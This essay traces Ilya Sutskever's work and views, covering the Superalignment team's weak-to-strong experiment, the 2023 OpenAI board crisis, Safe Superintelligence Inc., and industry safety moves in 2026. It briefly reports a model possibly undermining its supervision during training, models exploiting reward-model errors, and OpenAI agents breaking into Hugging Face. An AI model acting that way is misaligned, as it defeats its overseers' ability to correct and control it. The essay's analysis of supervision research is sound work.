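The team's main worry about human feedback was that people can only reward what they can judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's best-known paper, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. If graders cannot find a dangerous flaw in the code, they may rate the code as highly as sound code, or higher if it looks neater, and the model will learn to write more code like it.

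Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. Other AI systems would help people evaluate its work. Researchers would automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and would deliberately train misaligned models to check that their tests caught them. The plan is circular, because the first automated researcher has to be trustworthy before anyone can rely on its results. Building one at roughly human level helps, since people have a better chance of checking it. Sutskever and Leike acknowledged in a footnote to the announcement that a model might detect and undermine its supervision during training.

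OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to that point, over four years.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody in 2023 could test how well humans supervise a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues, who included Sutskever and Leike, replaced the human with a small language model and the superhuman system with a large one. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. These labels contain its mistakes.
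2. Train a large model on those flawed labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do the task. This is the ceiling.

The large model might simply copy the small one's mistakes. The researchers hoped that it already understood the task from pre-training, so that poor labels would be enough to show it which of its abilities to use. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

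PGR = (large model's accuracy with weak labels − small model's accuracy) / (ceiling − small model's accuracy)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the large model reaches 75% after training on the small model's labels. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 75%. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small model. A high PGR can still leave many errors. In this example, a large model with a PGR of 80% would be right 76% of the time and wrong 24% of the time.

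All the models came from the GPT-4 series, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor was thus a small relative of GPT-4 and not GPT-2 itself. The results differed greatly by task:

| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | Effect of the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Above 20% even across very large gaps, and often above 50% for the largest models | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest model, up from about 25% |
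| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Better, especially for the largest models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Higher by about 10 to 20 percentage points |

On the language tasks, the extra method changed the training loss to reward the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. As a result, the model copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. For chess, the researchers used a chain of models, each labelling examples for a slightly larger one. The chain gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on ChatGPT preferences.

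For the preference task, Sutskever and his coauthors first trained the large model to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without labels showing which answers people had liked. They based this step on the sentiment neuron, so his alignment research drew on his 2017 work on prediction.

These results are encouraging for language tasks, but the preference task matters most for alignment because it trains a reward model, and simple training on weak labels did worst there. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They tested only how accurately the reward model predicted preferences. They did not train another system to earn high scores from it, and during that training a system would start to find and exploit the reward model's errors.

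Burns and colleagues give two more reasons to think the real problem is harder. A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so it may copy its supervisor more easily than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's training text also probably contained the answers to many of the tasks in some form, while superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text, which could make it harder to bring out.

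Later theory supports some of this caution. A strong model can make up for some of its supervisor's weakness, but *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak supervisor and the training objective are the main limits on the result. The supervisor has to generalize well, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. The strong model also has to stop training on the weak labels before it learns their errors. Burns and colleagues saw this problem in practice. When the gap between models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the strong model had gone through its data once.

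### What became of the team

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never came close to receiving the promised compute and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. One said that nobody had defined how to count the 20%, so the team did not know whether to expect equal yearly amounts or most of it at the end.

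Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike publicly gave a similar account. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike on social media and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. But they put more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical work on future ones.

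Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever, the team's most influential leader, played no part in running it after November. The team published its main result, the weak-to-strong paper, in December, when he was its leader in name only.

### The memo, the vote and the reversal

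Sutskever gave his fullest account of the crisis under oath on 1 October 2025, when lawyers questioned him for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had spent at least a year considering whether to propose Altman's removal. He waited because it was not feasible until several directors had left and most of the remaining board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

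In autumn 2023 Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo by disappearing email because he worried it might leak. He did not show it to Altman because he felt that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

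Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever repeated her claims about why Altman and Brockman had each left an earlier job, without checking them with the people involved. He also did not speak to several colleagues he named as witnesses. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he called the board's process rushed, which he blamed on its inexperience. Although the directors moved quickly, Sutskever had spent a year considering whether to remove Altman, which would have been long enough to check the claims.

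The board removed Altman on 17 November 2023. Sutskever voted for the removal and told Altman about it. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* recounts that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but that hundreds threatened to quit. On 20 November he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, report that he also threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned later that week, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

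He never withdrew the accusations. At the trial on 11 May 2026, he testified that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the same testimony, he said he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He therefore seems to have regretted the consequences of the vote.

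Reuters reports that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence. His deposition supports a weaker claim, that he considered removing Altman for a year and collected the screenshots when the directors asked for them. He testified that his share in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and said in the deposition that he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. These financial ties make his criticism of Altman more credible, because the criticism could only hurt a company in which he owned so much.

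### Altman's answer and the verdict

At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether Altman had been honest. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They did not rule on his complaint that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI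 in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). Even a ruling on the merits would have been about OpenAI's duties as a charity, with Altman's removal only as background.

### A dispute over safety or over honesty?

Many observers saw the crisis as a fight over safety. Fortune (2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's co-author on AlexNet, as saying that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources for safety, while people like Altman, who were interested in profits, did not. The Superalignment team's trouble getting compute fits this view, as does one section of the memo, in which Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. But Sutskever testified in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

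The known parts of the memo mostly concern management. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He also had a personal grievance, complaining that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Toner similarly testified that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight.

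His behaviour after the vote also counts against the view that he acted simply out of concern for safety. He was "very unhappy" about a merger the board discussed that would have put Anthropic, a company founded with a focus on safety, in charge of OpenAI. Toner told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that his own answer in those circumstances was "definitely 'No'".

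When Sutskever left in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and its other leaders. This is weak evidence of what he thought. Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it or else lose their equity, and Sutskever had a great deal of equity. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause, but someone leaving could not have counted on that. However, the agreement did not require employees to praise OpenAI.

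The evidence best fits a dispute over honesty and management, with safety as one reason honesty mattered so much to Sutskever. A board that is supposed to ensure AGI benefits humanity depends on its chief executive for most of what it knows. If he misleads the board, it cannot do that job, even if they have no particular disagreement about safety. Sutskever made this connection in his remark about safe AGI at the trial, but that was two and a half years after the vote.

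### What the 2020 remarks foreshadow

In answer to a hypothetical question on the podcast, Sutskever described an ideal world in which humanity is the board and an AGI is the chief executive. The board tells the AGI what to do, and he raised no objection to the idea that it could always fire the AGI. Less than four years later, he sat on the OpenAI board that fired Altman as chief executive. His podcast answer does not appear to be a prediction of that decision. He had expressed doubts about Altman in 2017, but nothing in the episode refers to them.

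The crisis is more useful as a test of the mechanism he had relied on, the power to fire whoever is in charge. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but the decision did not last because employees would not work without him. The directors also had trouble learning what Altman was doing, and Sutskever hid the inquiry from him for fear that he would stop it. People overseeing a capable AI could face both problems. The crisis shows that the right to fire someone is of little use without good information and the cooperation of others, though one company's experience is weak evidence about AGI.

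By March 2023 he had also become less keen on letting an AGI run things. He told Patel that he would find it very unexciting if governments started running society as an AGI told them to, and that he preferred people to be free to make their own mistakes. In 2020 he had imagined an AGI carrying out what people voted for, so the two views are compatible, but he now put more emphasis on what an AGI should leave to people.

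His view of people with power changed more clearly. In 2020 he said he would find it trivial to give up control of an AGI, and that people can be better than we think when it really counts. In the 2025 deposition he expected that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will, with very few exceptions, be good at handling power, and that the choice will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard but not impossible for someone like a saint to end up in charge, and that it was still worth trying.

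## 2024 to 2026: Safe Superintelligence Inc. and the return to research

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. on 19 June 2024, about a month after he left OpenAI. Fortune reported that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple.

### The straight shot

In the founding statement on Safe Superintelligence's website, the founders promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They said they would work on safety and capabilities together, advancing capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They said that having no other products would spare them management overhead and product cycles, and that their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. This probably appealed to Sutskever because his Superalignment team had struggled to get computing power at a company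 with products to run.

Sutskever used "safe" to mean "safe like nuclear safety", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, not the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety". The statement does not explain the hard part of the plan, which is how the founders would know that safety was ahead. They also still had investors, who would presumably want a return at some point.

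SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. Meta then tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive.

### The end of pre-training

In December 2024 Sutskever gave a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which was honouring a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. He argued that pre-training as the field knew it would end. Pre-training needs both compute and data. Compute keeps growing as chips improve and companies build larger clusters, but there is only one internet, and he compared its data to a fossil fuel. As possible next steps he mentioned AI agents, synthetic data and using more compute when a model answers, but he did not claim to know which would work.

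He also showed a chart of brain mass against body mass. Most mammals fall along one line, but early humans and their close relatives fall along a steeper one. He took this as a precedent for finding a different way to scale. The chart illustrates well that a second kind of scaling can exist, but it contains no clue about what AI researchers should change.

Hardly anyone would dispute that data is finite, but that may not mean the end of pre-training, because developers might learn to get more out of the same text. Sutskever allowed for this in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, where he said that Google seemed to have done it with Gemini, though he knew this only from what people said on Twitter.

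### Research, scaling, research

Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tried many things to see what worked, and 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, though he put "error bars" on these dates. He said companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment. They knew that more data and compute would give a better model, whereas researchers might come back with nothing. As a result, everyone did the same thing, and there were soon more companies than ideas.

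Sutskever thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything, so he saw the field as returning to research, "just with big computers".

This history supports SSI's bet that a small company can compete. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it at increasingly large scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel also mentioned estimates that OpenAI was spending $5-6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that larger companies split their compute between many projects and that SSI had enough to prove its ideas. SSI may have enough to prove a single idea, but a company with less compute can test fewer ideas, and Sutskever would not say publicly what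 his main idea was.

### Why models generalize worse than people

In 2025, Sutskever thought the main problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". They did very well on hard tests, but a model asked to fix a bug in code could introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

He suggested that reinforcement learning was partly to blame. In pre-training, developers use all the data they can get, so they don't have to choose. In reinforcement learning, they have to decide which tasks to train on, and he thought they took inspiration from the tests they wanted to score well on. A model could then do well on the tests without becoming equally good at real work.

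Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

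Sutskever accepted that evolution gives people a head start in vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but already has excellent eyesight. He did not think evolution could explain how people learn mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. That ability suggested to him that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

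I find this suggestive but not conclusive. Evolution could have given people general abilities, such as planning and handling abstract symbols, that happen to be useful for programming. The second student also had years of schooling before those 100 hours.

Sutskever said human learning proves that better generalization is possible, the same kind of existence proof he had used for reasoning in 2020. This time he mentioned a possible obstacle, that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make them less like artificial neurons than he had assumed.

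Sutskever forecast that a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or roughly 2030 to 2045.

### Value functions and self-play

One improvement he expected was wider use of value functions, which estimate how well a task is going while the model is still working on it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model gets a single grade after finishing a problem and learns about every step from that grade, so it learns nothing during a long task until the end.

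Suppose a model takes 10,000 steps to write a program and chooses a bad approach at step 2,000. Without a value function, the first sign of trouble is the grade after step 10,000. With one, the estimated chance of success might fall from 60% to 10% by step 3,000, and training can use that drop to discourage the choice made at step 2,000 before the program is finished. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong.

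Patel objected that such estimates may be hard to learn, because a programmer often pursues a wrong idea and then recovers. Sutskever said this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he also said that a model without a value function can do anything that a model with one can, only more slowly. A value function would therefore make training more efficient but not necessarily fix poor generalization.

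Sutskever thought people have a very robust value function, and that emotions help to shape it. His example was a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever was recalling a single case from memory, and he used it only to suggest that pre-training might leave out something important.

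He had become less enthusiastic about self-play, the one extra ingredient for AGI he had named in 2020. It had interested him because it uses compute to create training material without needing data. But competing agents mainly learn to negotiate, strategize and handle conflict, which he now considered "too narrow". He thought the idea had survived in related methods, such as using one model to look for mistakes in another's work. Competition might also encourage agents to try different approaches to a problem.

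### From a straight shot to gradual release

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever said "Maybe". He still liked the idea of staying out of the market's "rat race", but he thought superintelligence might take a long time and saw great value in people seeing powerful AI out in the world. He said he now placed more importance on AI being deployed "incrementally and in advance".

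His reason was that people, including most of those who work on AI, can't properly imagine very powerful AI. He said that reading an essay about what an AI will do is very different from watching an AI do it. Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 partly to prepare the public as well, but mainly to hold back larger versions while researchers looked for misuse. In 2025 Sutskever argued for releasing systems so that governments, companies and the public would take their power seriously. The two arguments conflict when a model is both dangerous and instructive, and he did not say how to choose between them.

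He also said that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. The two plans differ more than this suggests, because OpenAI released its weakest version of GPT-2 first, while a company taking a straight shot would start with a system that was already superintelligent. If that first release went wrong, it could do much more damage.

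Sutskever imagined superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. GPT-2's parameters stayed the same after release unless someone retrained it. A system that keeps learning on the job would change after its developers had tested it, so they would have to keep testing it.

### AI that cares about sentient life

Sutskever told Patel that companies should aim for an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier than making it care about people alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he suggested that this is why they feel some empathy for animals. An AI might come to care about other sentient beings in the same way.

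The argument assumes that the AI will be sentient, which nobody knows how to check. Human empathy for animals is also a discouraging precedent, since many people who feel it still eat animals. Sutskever conceded that one might think this empathy isn't strong enough.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions or even quadrillions. With a trillion AIs and 8 billion people, people would make up less than 1% of the total. An AI that cared equally about every sentient being might then give human interests very little weight. Patel said this may be the wrong criterion if the goal is for people to keep some control over the future.

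"It's true," Sutskever replied, agreeing that it might not be the best criterion. He still thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He added that it would help if the power of the most powerful superintelligence were "somehow capped", though he was not sure how. A cap would limit what an AI with the wrong priorities could do, but it would not make those priorities any better for people, so it does not answer Patel's objection.

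Sutskever had a related worry that a sufficiently powerful system that single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal might produce results people would not like. He wondered whether the answer was to avoid building a reinforcement learning agent in the usual sense, noting that people pursue a reward for a while, tire of it and move on to another.

He also connected alignment to generalization. An AI has to learn human values and then act on them in new situations, and he suggested that failures at either might be cases of unreliable generalization. If he is right, the same research could make AI both more capable and safer, which would help justify SSI's plan to work on both together. But an AI could understand human values in new situations and still not care about them. Sutskever found it mysterious how evolution made people care about something as abstract as their standing in society.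 He considered the theory that evolution does this by picking out a fixed location in the brain, but rejected it because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half.

### Have current methods petered out?

In November 2025 Sutskever predicted that what companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out". He thought they would keep improving their models and could earn enormous revenue, but would not reach human-like learning this way.

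A year later there was no sign of a slowdown. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), who work at the AI evaluation organization METR, analysed data that OpenAI had published on 13 of its models. The data show how well each model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts OpenAI's own code that was kept out of its training, measured by log-perplexity (lower is better). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

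Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

This is evidence against the view, which some took from the NeurIPS talk, that pre-training was nearly exhausted. It less clearly refutes Sutskever, who told Patel that companies might move to "souped-up pre-training" with a different recipe. He also didn't say when pre-training would peter out, so one year of good results cannot disprove his prediction.

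The cause of the acceleration is also unclear. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI may just have been catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and compute at once. If so, the fast decline may not last.

The loss data provide little evidence about generalization in Sutskever's sense. They show that newer models are better at predicting unfamiliar code from a familiar source, but not whether a model needs less practice than before to learn a new skill, or whether skill in one area carries over to another. They also leave out reinforcement learning, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Sutskever's two-students example was mainly about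 that later stage of training.

METR has also looked into why OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend when two broader measures of capability did not. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll (2026), METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has published more direct evidence on his claim. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures of capability at around the time that companies began to use more reinforcement learning and let models reason at length. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have accelerated because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on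 that kind of setting. The result is what one would expect if models improve most at what they practise, but it comes from a single benchmark and may have other explanations.

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Sutskever's view. One would not expect a student who had only memorized techniques to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and the result does not show that the same model could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person. On balance, the evidence from 2026 counts against the idea that current methods were close to their limit but leaves his claim about generalization open.

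### Have the companies become more cautious?

Sutskever also predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI began to feel powerful, and that fierce competitors would work together on it. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were already beginning to do so.

OpenAI did become more cautious in 2026, for much the reason he gave. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites the incident in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models in training have no internet connection, and the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds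 of an order, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

Outside pressure probably also mattered. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links the change to the security incidents and to resignations and public warnings by former researchers. By then, Altman had discussed with his staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies.

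Cooperation has gone less far. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that in November Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to coordinate a slowdown. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Companies rarely publish these curves. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used a second essay on pacing AI development to set out what he thought legislation should include.

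On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal is close to the cap on power that Sutskever had suggested a year earlier, though he had not known how to arrange it.

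Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity would also be an incomplete basis for a limit, because a company could use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss.

Sutskever's prediction about caution has therefore held up well, at least at OpenAI, which says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". His prediction about cooperation has held up moderately well. Competitors are sharing data and proposals, but they have not agreed to a binding common limit.

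### Nvidia's investment and the missing model

On 27 July 2026 SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. NVIDIA (2026) said it had made a "substantial investment" after getting a rare look at SSI's research, and that access to its new Vera Rubin chips would increase SSI's compute "by an order of magnitude". It did not disclose the amount, but according to Verdict, Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. Until then SSI had mainly used Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

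"We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. This is compatible with his earlier claim to Patel, which was only that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas. Nvidia's view of the research is some evidence that it is promising, but Nvidia also gains a prominent customer. The announcement still called SSI a "straight-shot" company with one product, so his "Maybe" in 2025 had not changed its official plan.

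In August, rumours spread that SSI was about to release a model. The most specific came from Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI. He said the company planned to launch its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, then wrote that he had been given access to the year's most important new model. He did not name its maker, but others connected it to SSI, as the Chinese outlet Jiqizhixin (2026) recounts. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) cited unnamed experts who believed the model could update its own parameters while reading. SSI did not confirm any of these claims.

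SSI did not launch anything in August. It had still published no model or research paper by November, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take*, and there was no sign of either by early December. Sutskever had told Patel that people who want others to understand powerful AI have "got to be showing the thing", but SSI had shown its work only to people such as Nvidia's staff. FutureSearch estimated an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, down from 38% in August, and a 42% chance that it would release nothing before the end of 2028.
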